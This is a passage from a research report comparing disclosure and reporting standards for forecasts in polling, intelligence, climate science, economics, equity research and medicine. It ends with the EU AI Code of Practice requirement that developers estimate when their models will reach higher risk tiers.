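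The House of Lords Liaison Committee noted that Britain has no formal regulation of political polling apart from a ban on publishing certain results while people are voting. A parliamentary inquiry into polling therefore addressed its most important recommendations to the council instead of the government. The council is small, with about £28,000 in the bank in early 2025, and handles few complaints. In 2022 it received none within its remit. In 2024 it upheld one, about a firm that published data late, and took no further action because the firm had published the data before the complaint was made.

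Its rules have also fallen behind the forecasts. In the 2024 general election, journalists mostly asked the council about a method that combines a very large poll with census data to project a winner in every constituency. Firms that publish these projections have to give each party's vote share or chance of winning in each seat, but the rules cover little else about them. The British Polling Council's *Minutes of the Annual General Meeting 2025* (2025) record that the officers said the rules had "failed to keep pace with events" and that members agreed to draft guidelines for the new method. The member firms fund the council and write the rules they would have to follow. At the meeting, they also objected to the rule against selective quotation, partly because clients might commission less research to test campaign messages.

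### American intelligence agencies

US intelligence analysts write forecasts that most people never see but that can lead their readers to go to war. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets standards for this work in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts have to describe the quality of their sources, separate information from assumptions, consider alternative explanations, and say whether a judgement has changed since their last report. Another standard calls for accurate judgements, which goes beyond disclosure.

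Under the rule on uncertainty, "likely" means a probability of 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95%, "almost certain" 95–99%, and "roughly even chance" 45–55%. Matching terms cover events that probably won't happen. Analysts may also state a level of confidence, such as "high confidence", but not in the same sentence as a probability.

Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how good the evidence for that judgement is. Suppose two analysts each think there is a 70% chance that a country will test a missile this year. One has satellite photographs, intercepted messages and a record of earlier tests. The other has a single informant. Both should write "likely", but the first might have high confidence and the second low. A reader should expect the second analyst's estimate to change much more when new evidence arrives. If either wrote "we have high confidence that a test is likely",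 many readers would think the test was almost certain.

This rule exists largely because of the intelligence failure over Iraq. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' most authoritative kind of report, listed under "high confidence" the judgement that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles. The estimate labelled its confidence but didn't explain what the labels meant or what they were based on. In 2004 Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which requires officials to check whether reports "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments". The first version of the directive followed in June 2007. ODNI cites the Act among its legal authorities in the 2015 version, which added the table of probability words.

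Congress was responding to the attacks of 11 September 2001 as well as to Iraq. Analysts had known about the problem for half a century. In 1951 an estimate described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote it, meant odds of about 65 to 35. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent proposed a table linking words to percentages, and published an account of the episode in 1964. In January 1976, after senior officials complained about the quality of intelligence, the Defense Intelligence Agency tried printing percentages in two of its main series of reports. Neither approach became a rule for every agency until 11 September and Iraq had persuaded Congress to act.

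Officials within the intelligence community enforce the directive. Evaluators grade samples of finished reports, analysts can take complaints to an ombudsman, and a later amendment requires annual training. The public can't check compliance because most reports are secret. The intelligence community has a disclosure standard despite this secrecy, but analysts disclose their uncertainty only to the officials they serve.

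### Climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a United Nations body whose volunteer scientists assess research on the climate every few years. Like the intelligence agencies, it separates likelihood from confidence. Its guidance note of 2010, which authors also used for the report completed in 2023, asks them to rate the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and how far it agrees (low, medium or high). They combine the two into a level of confidence from "very low" to "very high". If the evidence allows, they may then state a probability in words with fixed meanings. The same words mean different things in the two fields:

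| US intelligence | Probability | IPCC | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

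An intelligence analyst would call a 60% chance "likely", while a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so an author who writes "likely" hasn't ruled out a 99% chance. A forecaster who uses either vocabulary without saying which will mislead some readers, and printing the number would be simpler.

IPCC authors must also give a description in the underlying chapter of how they got from the evidence to the rating, which the guidance calls a traceable account. Nobody outside the panel can punish an author who omits it, but scientists and governments review the drafts, and governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

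In a well-known error, the IPCC stated in 2007 that the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. The claim came from a report by the campaign group WWF, not from a scientific study, and glaciologists considered it physically impossible. The panel expressed regret in January 2010. In March it and the United Nations asked the InterAcademy Council, which represents the world's science academies, to review the panel's procedures.

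The order of events suggests that the InterAcademy Council's review reinforced the IPCC's 2010 guidance on uncertainty rather than prompting it. IPCC authors had received their first such guidance in 2000 and a revision in 2005, each time for the next assessment. They drafted the 2010 version at a meeting in California in early July, and the Council published its review on 30 August. The reviewers criticised authors for attaching high confidence to vague statements with little evidence, and asked for the kind of traceable account that the new draft already required. The glacier error may have made the drafters more careful, but they were due to revise the guidance anyway. The new rules that followed most directly from the affair, in 2011, were a procedure for correcting errors and a policy on conflicts of interest.

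The glacier claim also shows that a standard vocabulary can't replace a check on the evidence, because the claim would still have been false if it had used the clearer "very likely." It did include a likelihood, but the wording mixed up the panel's two scales.

Climate scientists, like AI forecasters with long horizons, make statements that nobody can check soon, such as those about 2100. Warming by then also depends on how much carbon dioxide people choose to emit, so the IPCC publishes projections for several scenarios. In its 2021 report, the best estimate of warming by the last two decades of this century was 1.4°C if emissions fell very quickly, 2.7°C in a middle scenario and 4.4°C if they rose steeply. For the middle scenario, the "very likely" range was 2.1 to 3.5°C. That probability applies only if emissions follow the scenario, and the IPCC doesn't give a probability that they will.

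In 2001 the climatologist Stephen Schneider objected to this omission, arguing that if scientists won't say which scenarios are more probable, policymakers will have to guess, and will often guess worse. The researchers who built the scenarios replied that emissions, unlike the outcomes of a physical experiment, depend on political choices, and that assigning probabilities would suggest knowledge nobody has. Both arguments apply to AI timelines that assume no deliberate slowdown. Schneider's is stronger where readers will treat the date as an unconditional forecast.

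Publishing a forecast's assumptions helps readers work out later why it was wrong. In 2020 the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature from models published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with the warming that followed, and 14 were once the researchers adjusted for differences between the assumed and actual emissions and other influences on the climate. They could distinguish errors in the climate models from errors in the assumed emissions only because the modellers had stated their assumptions. If the AI Futures Project's dates pass without a superhuman AI researcher, readers will similarly want to know whether the model was wrong or someone slowed the work down.

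### Official economic forecasts

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecasts the economy and the public finances for the government. The Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 requires it to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts and publish the results at least once a year. The assessments compare each forecast with what happened and divide the error among causes such as changes in government policy or surprises in the economy. Of the rules in these five fields, only this one requires forecasters to evaluate their own accuracy.

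The duty has affected the OBR's forecasts. For years the OBR expected growth in British productivity (output per hour worked) to return to roughly its old rate, but it didn't. In its October 2017 assessment, the OBR showed how persistent this error was and said it would probably cut its growth assumption significantly. A month later it lowered its forecast of productivity growth by an average of 0.7 percentage points a year.

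The OBR must base its forecasts on the government's current policies, and the law forbids it to consider alternatives. In this respect its forecasts are projections, and their accuracy depends on what ministers disclose. In October 2024 the OBR reported that the Treasury had not disclosed £9.5 billion of pressure on departments' budgets when the OBR prepared its March forecast. The Treasury accepted the OBR's recommendations for sharing more information.

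The documented reason for creating the OBR is a conflict of interest rather than a single scandal. Until 2010 the Treasury made the official forecasts, and the chancellor who ran it had an interest in good news. Its forecasts of government borrowing had repeatedly been too optimistic, and a large deficit after the financial crisis made the problem more urgent. The Conservatives proposed an independent office in 2008, and in May 2010 their new chancellor, George Osborne, said that handing over the forecasts would remove "the temptation to fiddle the figures".

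A forecasting failure led to the Bank of England's reform. In early 2021 the Bank expected inflation to stay close to its 2% target, but inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022. In 2023 the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. He reported in April 2024 that the Bank's accuracy had worsened markedly, but that other central banks and forecasters had done about as badly. Much of the review concerned out-of-date software and weaknesses in the Bank's main economic model, which a disclosure rule wouldn't have fixed.

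Bernanke also recommended that the Bank eliminate the fan charts it had used since 1996 to show uncertainty, in which coloured bands spread out around the forecast to cover 90% of the likely outcomes. He thought readers learned little from them about which risks worried the policymakers. He advised the Bank to put less weight on its central forecast and publish a few alternative scenarios, such as one in which wages keep rising quickly, and explain what it would do in each.

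A second problem was that the central forecast assumed interest rates would follow the path financial markets expected. In November 2022 markets expected rates to rise above 5%, and on that assumption the Bank forecast a long recession and inflation far below target. It also said that rates would probably peak lower than markets expected. The most prominent forecast in the report therefore described a future the Bank did not expect, and readers had to understand the assumption to know this.

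The Bank accepted all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations. In November 2024 it described three cases for how long high inflation might persist, and in May 2025 it published projections for two alternative scenarios. Since November 2025 it has also published a short statement from each member of the committee that sets interest rates, so readers can see which risks each member considers most important.

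### Stock market analysts

Equity analysts at banks advise investors to buy, hold or sell a company's shares, and usually predict the share price. The US rules for them are mostly about conflicts of interest, because the analyst's bank may also earn fees from the company.

Between 2002 and 2003 American regulators introduced two sets of requirements. In May 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved rules written by the New York Stock Exchange and by the body that supervised brokers, now called the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Under these rules a research report has to include:

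- what each rating means, such as how far a "buy" should outperform the market;
- the share of all the companies the firm covers that it rates buy, hold and sell, and the share of each group that had recently paid it for investment banking;
- a chart of the share price, marked with the dates on which the analyst changed the rating or the price target;
- the method behind the price target, and the risks that could prevent the shares from reaching it;
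- any financial interest that the analyst or the firm has in the company.

The SEC itself issued the second set, Regulation Analyst Certification, which took effect in April 2003. Analysts must certify in each report that it accurately reflects their personal views, and state whether any of their pay depends on the recommendation. If any does, they must give its source and amount.

A reader learns little from a "buy" rating if the firm gives that rating to 70% of companies, and even less if those include most of the companies that pay the firm for other work. The chart shows the share price and the analyst's targets together, so the reader can check in a few seconds whether the analyst kept raising the target while the price fell.

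The rules followed scandals over analysts' recommendations. In 2000, around the time internet shares crashed, only about 1% of analysts' recommendations were to sell. In April 2002, Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, published extracts from the emails of Henry Blodget, Merrill Lynch's star internet analyst. In them, Blodget called one company "a piece of junk" while the bank publicly recommended its shares. Merrill Lynch paid $100 million to settle the case the following month.

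Reform had begun before Spitzer published the emails. Congress held hearings on analysts' conflicts of interest in the summer of 2001, and the industry's trade association responded with voluntary guidelines. The energy company Enron went bankrupt that December, and many analysts had recommended its shares until shortly before the end. The exchange and the brokers' regulator proposed their rules in February 2002, two months before the emails came out. The emails made those rules harder to oppose and led to tougher ones. In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which required rules on analysts' conflicts, and the SEC proposed its certification rule a few days later.

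In April 2003 ten large firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges that their banking business had influenced their research. Blodget and another well-known analyst, Jack Grubman, accepted lifetime bans from the securities industry. The settlement also required the firms to separate their analysts from their bankers, pay for independent research to give to their customers, and publish their analysts' past ratings and price targets so that outsiders could compare the analysts' accuracy.

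## What makes a reporting standard take hold, and does it improve reporting?

A reporting standard could lead authors to report more of the items it lists, make their work easier to check, or make their results more accurate, but improving one doesn't guarantee improving the others. A forecaster who adds an 80% interval to a date has reported one more item, but readers still can't check the calculation without the data and code, and the date is no more likely to be right. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have counted the reported items in thousands of papers but have rarely studied whether readers could check the work or whether the results were accurate.

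### Trial reports in journals that endorse CONSORT

CONSORT, the checklist for clinical trials, dates from 1996. More than 600 journals endorse it, according to *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals*.

Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, summarise their review for Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence. The review covered 50 evaluations of 16,604 trials. Twenty-nine evaluations compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that didn't. The endorsing journals did better on 25 of 27 measures of completeness, and five of those differences were statistically significant at the strict 1% level.

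The largest statistically significant gain for a single item was in reporting allocation concealment, which keeps the staff who enrol patients from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. Staff who know can steer sicker patients into one group. Trials in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe allocation concealment adequately (99% interval 1.25 to 2.61). If 30 of every 100 trials in other journals did so, about 54 of every 100 in endorsing journals would.

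The review is weaker evidence than its size suggests. None of the evaluations assigned journals to CONSORT at random, so the endorsing journals may have had better editors or more careful authors. Three of the review's five authors had led the development of CONSORT, and a fourth worked for the group behind it. But the review probably understates what a strict rule could do, because it counted journals that only recommended the checklist as endorsing CONSORT.

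Reports of randomized trials have become more complete over time. Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, used a language model to score 21,041 trial reports against CONSORT. The average report covered 27% of the items before 1990 and 57% after 2010. Across all years, only 16% of reports explained how the researchers concealed the allocation. Human reviewers fully agreed with 81% of the model's judgements in a sample of 70 papers, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. The trend doesn't isolate the effect of CONSORT, since medical research changed in many other ways over those decades.

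### What happened when journals asked for more

Experiments at journals can separate the effect of a rule from the quality of the journal. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) reports a 2015 experiment that randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts on animal research submitted to PLOS ONE into two groups. Authors in one group received an email asking them to complete the checklist from ARRIVE, the guidelines for reporting animal experiments, and authors in the other group did not. No accepted paper in either group complied fully with the guidelines.

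Full compliance was a very demanding test, because the assessors scored each paper on about 100 questions. But the request for a checklist also improved only one of 38 individual items. The share of papers describing how the animals were kept rose from 52% to 74%. The journal sent manuscripts to peer review even if their authors had ignored two requests, and nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts.

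Reminding peer reviewers of reporting guidelines didn't improve reporting either. In *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (2023), Speich, Mann and colleagues emailed reviewers a list of the ten most important and most neglected items. In 243 published trial reports, authors covered 69% of those items when reviewers had received the email and 67% when they hadn't. In 178 published trial protocols (plans for trials), the figure was 46% in both groups.

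Nature's journals had more success with a checklist that, from May 2013, life sciences authors had to complete when revising their papers. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) examined whether papers on animal experiments reported four items: whether the researchers assigned animals to groups at random, whether they assessed the results without knowing each animal's group, how they chose the sample size, and whether they excluded any animals. The share of papers that reported all four rose from none of 203 to 31 of 181, while in similar papers from other publishers it stayed at about one in 170. The checklist required authors only to disclose whether they had used these methods, not to use them.

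The timing may explain part of the difference from PLOS ONE, because an author revising a paper for *Nature* is close to publication and has a strong reason to cooperate. The *Nature* study also tested four items instead of 100. However, it wasn't randomised, and five out of six papers still fell short. Urging authors to be more rigorous seems to achieve less on its own. *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric* used an automated score for rigour and found that *Nature*'s papers improved markedly, while those in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published several reports urging more rigour, went from 3.33 in 2015 to 3.42 in 2019.

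Help at the writing stage looks promising. In *Enhancing reporting through structure*, master's students who wrote trial protocols in a template built around a reporting checklist covered an average of 8.2 of the checklist's ten core items, compared with about 6.5 for earlier students without the template. The effect may be smaller for senior researchers, who follow instructions less readily than students do. A checklist offered after the paper is finished probably helps less. *GoodReports* compared 20 manuscripts before and after their authors completed a checklist, and only five had become more complete.

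### Papers on prediction models

TRIPOD, published in 2015, is the medical checklist closest to forecasting. It covers models that estimate a patient's chance of having a disease or a later outcome, such as a heart attack within ten years. *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis* states that TRIPOD doesn't prescribe how to build a model and isn't a measure of a study's quality.

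Zamanipoor Najafabadi, Ramspek and colleagues (2020), in *TRIPOD statement*, scored 32 papers from 2012–2014 and 38 from 2016–2017, all from seven leading medical journals. The earlier papers reported 74% of the applicable items and the later ones 76%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Reporting improved on 16 items and got worse on 17. It was no better in papers that cited TRIPOD or in journals that required it. The journal comparison may slightly understate the effect of a requirement, because the researchers classified journals by their rules at the time of writing, and some journals may have introduced theirs after 2017.

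The same papers did show better model testing. For example, the share that checked calibration rose from 66% to 87%. TRIPOD's explanatory guide recommends such checks, so it might have influenced the methods without affecting the reporting, but researchers may equally have been adopting them anyway.

TRIPOD+AI, published in April 2024, updates TRIPOD to cover models built with machine learning. The first audits are discouraging, though they show more about the state of the field than about the effect of the new checklist. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues, 2026) found that machine learning studies reported 28% of the items in TRIPOD+AI, while studies using conventional statistics reported 38% of those in TRIPOD. Almost all of these studies came out in 2020 and 2021, before TRIPOD+AI was published.

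In *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality*, Singh (2025) compared 522 abstracts about AI models in orthopaedics from the 18 months before TRIPOD+AI was published and the 18 months after. An uncertainty range for the model's performance appeared in 19% of the earlier abstracts and 17% of the later ones. No abstract in either period met all four criteria that Singh checked. One person did all the scoring. Many of the later authors will have finished their work before the guidelines appeared, so a slower effect is still possible.

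Adherence percentages from different audits aren't comparable. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* reports average adherence to TRIPOD+AI of 60% across 28 studies, more than double the figure for COVID-19 models. Partheniadis and colleagues gave credit for an item only if a paper reported every part of it, and a more lenient scorer would give the same papers higher marks. An AI forecasting standard would need published scoring rules before anyone could say whether forecasters followed it.

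### Completed checklists and missing information

Authors sometimes tick a checklist item that their paper doesn't report. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018, *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported…*) chose 12 trials at random from three journals that publish authors' checklists. Six trials came with the wrong checklist, because their designs needed one of CONSORT's specialised versions. Of the other six, only one paper fully matched what its authors had claimed on the six items checked.

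In one case the authors ticked the item on allocation concealment but wrote only that they had made a card for each possible order of the tests and that someone had picked one "blindly" for each participant. A reader can't tell from this how the researchers kept the order hidden, or whether they fixed it before the treatment began. The authors may well have thought this was enough. Blanco and colleagues suggest that editors and reviewers see a completed form and assume that the information is there.

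Twelve trials are too few to estimate how common this is, but *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies*, a review of animal research, found the same problem. Eighteen of 250 studies from 2018 claimed to comply with ARRIVE, but none of the 18 did so fully. Three included a completed checklist, but some important information about the animals' welfare was marked "not relevant".

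Trained people have to read the checklist answers. *Trials*, a journal that publishes many protocols, has 18 specialist reviewers and editors to do this. *The SPIRIT Checklist* explains that they often find gaps that other peer reviewers missed, including items that authors left blank or marked "N/A" without a reason.

### How journal editors got trials registered

Trial registration is the clearest case of a rule that took hold because journals could refuse to publish studies that broke it. A company that runs ten trials of a drug and publishes only the three that went well will mislead doctors, even if each paper is sound. A public register that lists trials when they start lets outsiders see which ones never reported results. Demand for such a register grew after the public learned of undisclosed safety problems with the painkiller Vioxx and the antidepressant Paxil.

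American law already required companies to register some clinical trials, mainly those of new drugs for serious conditions, but it did not cover many others. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members' journals would not publish unregistered trials. Researchers had to register new trials before enrolling patients, and had until 13 September 2005 to register those already under way.

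Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) found in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* that the number of trials in the US government's register rose by 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714, between 20 May and 11 October. New registrations peaked sharply in the weeks around the 13 September deadline, and the number of organisations registering trials nearly tripled.

The existing law can't explain most of this rise. Companies had registered 77 trials not covered by the law as of May, and 1,348 by October. Over the same period, the number of treatment trials registered by universities, foundations and similar organisations rose from 273 to 4,825. Few researchers could ignore the editors, because a trial that no leading journal will publish does little for a scientist's career or a drug's reputation. Registering was also easy, since it only meant filling in an online form.

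Many of the forms contained little information. In May, 120 of Merck's 132 entries gave a vague description such as "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name, but by October only one of its 184 entries did. A quarter of the trials that companies registered over the summer left the main outcome blank. Pfizer completed that field in 221 of 224 entries and Novartis in 8 of 239. Researchers who don't name the main outcome in advance can later pick whichever measure came out best. An AI forecaster could similarly write only "AGI" under "forecast target", which wouldn't show readers what was being forecast and would let the forecaster choose a definition later.

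The editors had foreseen this and, according to *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias*, warned that they would treat an entry as inadequate if it had "missing fields or fields that contain uninformative terminology". But the register's staff could not require a drug's name, and the editors would not see a paper until the trial was over, perhaps years later.

Enforcement also weakened after the deadline. Registrations in Japan's main register also peaked in September 2005, then fell below 40 trials a month for about two and a half years, according to *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*. They stayed at that level for a year after a government grant programme began requiring applicants to register their trials. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites a 2009 finding that 28% of the trials in ten leading journals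 were still unregistered. Even so, registration became normal practice within a few years, which none of the checklists for writing papers has achieved.

### Legal duties without enforcement

Since 2007, American law has also required the sponsors of many trials to post their results publicly within a year of completion. Regulators can fine those who don't up to $10,000 a day, as the reporter Steenhuysen noted. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of them, and for 64% in total. Compliance had stopped improving in mid-2018, which DeVito and colleagues attributed to a lack of enforcement.

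Nearly two decades after Congress passed the law, 30% of the trials very likely to be covered by it still had no reported results, according to a press release from the American drug regulator (FDA, 2026). The agency had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers to ask them to comply voluntarily.

A poorly enforced law still seems to achieve more than a recommendation. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that only 1.6% of the universities' trials had reported results as the World Health Organization recommends, and that the American law covered hardly any of the trials with missing results. Universities report more slowly than companies even when the law applies to them, so part of the gap between this 1.6% and the 41% under the law reflects who ran the trials.

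Companies complied fully in one group of trials, those they used to win approval for new psychiatric and neurological drugs. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* found that companies had posted results for 10 of the 101 trials that predated the law's requirements and for all 41 of the later ones, usually within 30 days of the drug's approval. A plausible reason is that these companies were already dealing with the regulator that could refuse to let them sell the drugs.

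### Whether readers can check more, and whether results are more accurate

The studies above show that some rules get authors to report more. There is much less evidence on whether readers can then check the work. None of these studies gave readers fuller and sparser versions of a paper and counted the errors those readers found.

The best indirect evidence comes from comparing sources that rules had made public. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared the results of late-stage trials in the register with those in leading journals and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of the trials. Nobody could have made this comparison without the register. But the discrepancies had got past the authors and the journals, so publishing the data didn't mean that anyone had checked them.

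Readers can often understand a partly reported result but not test it. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* reviewed 75 models for patients with sepsis and rated the reporting in 41 of the studies as good. Most studies scored how well their model told high-risk patients from low-risk ones, but many omitted what others would need to rebuild it, such as the code or how the researchers had handled missing data. An AI forecast with a well-defined target but no published model would have the same problem.

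The review of psychiatric and neurological drugs comes closest to testing whether the law improved accuracy. Of 29 earlier trials without a clearly positive result, companies left ten unpublished and published seven with a misleading interpretation. They published all six later trials of this kind, one with a misleading interpretation. The published record as a whole improved, but six trials are very few, and the law didn't make any single trial more accurate.

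The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, the latest version of the checklist, notes that incomplete reporting may go along with biased estimates of how well treatments work. Fuller reporting wouldn't necessarily remove that bias, because careless researchers may both run worse trials and describe them worse. A complete description doesn't fix a careless trial, but it does let readers discount it. Similarly, fuller disclosure would help readers learn which forecasts to ignore. None of this evidence suggests that a disclosure standard would make AI timelines more accurate.

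### Conditions for adoption, and which of them AI forecasting meets

The table compares the conditions that seem to have helped standards spread in medicine, in the fields with forecasting rules, and in AI forecasting.

| Field | Visible failure | Gatekeeper | Legal duty | Frequent outcomes to score | Shared format or tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial reports | Many poor reports, no single scandal | Journals, which seldom check | No | Not applicable | Checklist and flow diagram |
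| Trial registration | Hidden risks of Vioxx and Paxil | Journal editors | For some trials | Not applicable | Online register with fixed fields |
| Medical prediction models | Poor reports found by reviewers | Some journals, with no measurable effect | No | Yes, patients' outcomes | Checklist |
| Epidemic forecasts | Zika | The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, for its combined forecast | No | Weekly counts | The Hub's quantiles |
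| Election polls | 1948 in the US, 2015 in Britain | None, apart from censure or membership rules | No | Elections | Lists of required facts |
| US intelligence | 11 September and Iraq | The agencies, as employers | Yes | Some events, mostly secret | Table of probability words |
| Climate assessments | Himalayan glaciers | The IPCC's reviewers and governments | No | Only over decades | Scales of likelihood and confidence |
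| British official economic forecasts | Optimistic borrowing forecasts | Parliament, which set the office's duties | Yes | Every year | Annual evaluation |
| Equity research | Internet shares and Enron | Regulators, who can ban analysts | Yes | Share prices | Table of ratings and price chart |
| AI forecasts | Disputes, but no costly public failure | None for websites and forums | Only for some company statements | Test scores, but not distant milestones | None |

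The pattern is only suggestive, because every field compared here except AI forecasting already has a standard, and the comparison omits fields where a proposed standard failed. A visible failure seems to get a rule considered without ensuring that anyone adopts it. American pollsters waited 38 years after the 1948 election to make their disclosure list compulsory, whereas Wall Street's regulators, who could punish people, acted within about two years of the first congressional hearings. The rules with the quickest effect came from those who controlled something authors wanted, such as publication in a leading journal or a place in the Hub's combined forecast.

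AI forecasting lacks such a gatekeeper. AI 2027 appeared on its authors' own website, and other influential forecasts appear on blogs, forums and research groups' sites, where no editor can reject them. A journal's refusal to print an undocumented forecast would have little effect on someone who had already reached a million readers. Platforms such as Metaculus control their own questions, which is why those come with resolution criteria, but they can't control how people quote the resulting dates. Funders have some influence over the groups they pay, though the Japanese grant programme's experience suggests that their conditions may take a while to work.

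It isn't clear that AI forecasting has had such a visible failure either. The errors in AI 2027 embarrassed its authors, but mainly among people who already followed the subject. Todd found that most forecasters expected slower progress than occurred, but because so many made the same mistake, nobody had to answer for it as Gallup and the intelligence agencies did for theirs.

Forecasts that resolve soon give forecasters a practical reason to disclose their target and uncertainty, because they can't take part in scoring without both. A forecast of the longest AI time horizon at the end of the year, for example, resolves within months. A forecast that superintelligence will arrive in 2035 gives no such reason, since its author may face no consequences for vagueness for a decade. Some long-range forecasts do contain earlier predictions that can be scored. AI 2027 made predictions for 2025,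 which its authors later scored. But such scores provide little evidence about the assumptions that matter most later, such as how quickly AI will improve once it does most of the research.

A shared format is the condition that AI forecasters could most easily create themselves. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub needed no new law or ruling by journal editors, and a similar format would suit forecasts of AI test scores. But the CDC used the Hub's forecasts, and a hub for AI would probably need a user that forecasters care about as much.

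## What must AI developers already disclose about the capabilities they expect?

AI forecasters have no common reporting rules, but the companies that build AI systems, which are among the best informed forecasters, already have to disclose something about the future. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice agree to estimate when their models will reach the next level of danger and to show those estimates to a regulator. Some American states require the largest developers to publish how they manage risks, but apparently not what they expect their models to do next. American securities law requires publicly traded companies to warn investors about risks to their future, but not to say when they expect anything to happen.

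### The timeline clause in the EU's code

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models on the market. Companies can meet these obligations by following a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, contains the closest thing in any regulation to a reporting standard for AI forecasts.

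Each company that signs this chapter writes a framework describing how it manages risks. For each serious risk, the company normally defines measurable levels of capability, called tiers, and at least one tier must be beyond what the model can do. Companies must define tiers for four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation.

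Under Measure 1.1, the company must then estimate when it "reasonably" foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. Suppose a company defines three tiers of hacking ability and its best model has reached the lowest. It must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds that tier, but it needn't say when it expects to reach the third. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company can base it on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other developers. The company must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

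METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, shows what a complete forecast entry could look like. It has blanks for the probability of exceeding the current tier within some number of months, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and the justification, assumptions and uncertainties. Its sample tier for cyberattacks covers models that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. A hypothetical company might put its 10th percentile for reaching that tier at March 2027, its median at September 2027 and its 90th percentile at December 2029, assuming that its computing budget grows as planned.

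The clause covers any model the company will "have", whether or not it plans to release it. It also requires more than disclosure, because a company that has never made such a forecast has to make one. But it doesn't prescribe a method or a level of accuracy, or limit how wide the range can be. A company that wrote "between 2027 and 2040" and gave its reasons would arguably comply.

Each company also defines its own tiers, so the dates aren't comparable. METR's template suggests a tier for automated AI research that a model reaches if it can complete realistic eight-hour machine learning projects half the time, or if it makes researchers more than twice as fast. A developer that set the tier at a threefold speedup would honestly report a later date, even if its models were just as good.

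Companies must keep their frameworks up to date and reassess them at least every 12 months. They must give each revision a date and version number, and explain what changed and why. At METR's faster growth rate, AI's time horizon grows nearly sevenfold in a year, so an estimate revised only once a year can be badly out of date.

Two provisions reduce the risk for a company that answers candidly. Under recital (d), part of the introductory text used to interpret the Code, information about future developments "will be understood as subject to change", so the regulator shouldn't treat an estimate as a promise. Measure 1.4 requires the company to give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of approving it. The AI Office has to protect commercial secrets, so the company can give it a date that competitors would like to know.

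The Code also requires a shorter-range forecast in the report a company sends the AI Office before putting a model on the market. The report must describe in general terms how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, and how future models may differ in their abilities and tendencies. The company usually has to update the report every six months for its most capable models. The forecasts don't need dates or probabilities, but the AI Office could compare each one with the next model to see how well the company anticipated its own progress.

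### How the clause developed and who signed it

Under a provision headed "Forecasting risks" in the first draft of the Code, from November 2024, companies would have given "best effort estimates" of when they expected to develop models that triggered certain risk indicators. The second draft followed on 19 December, according to the European Commission. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety measures in the third draft, from March 2025, with policies that leading companies had already published.

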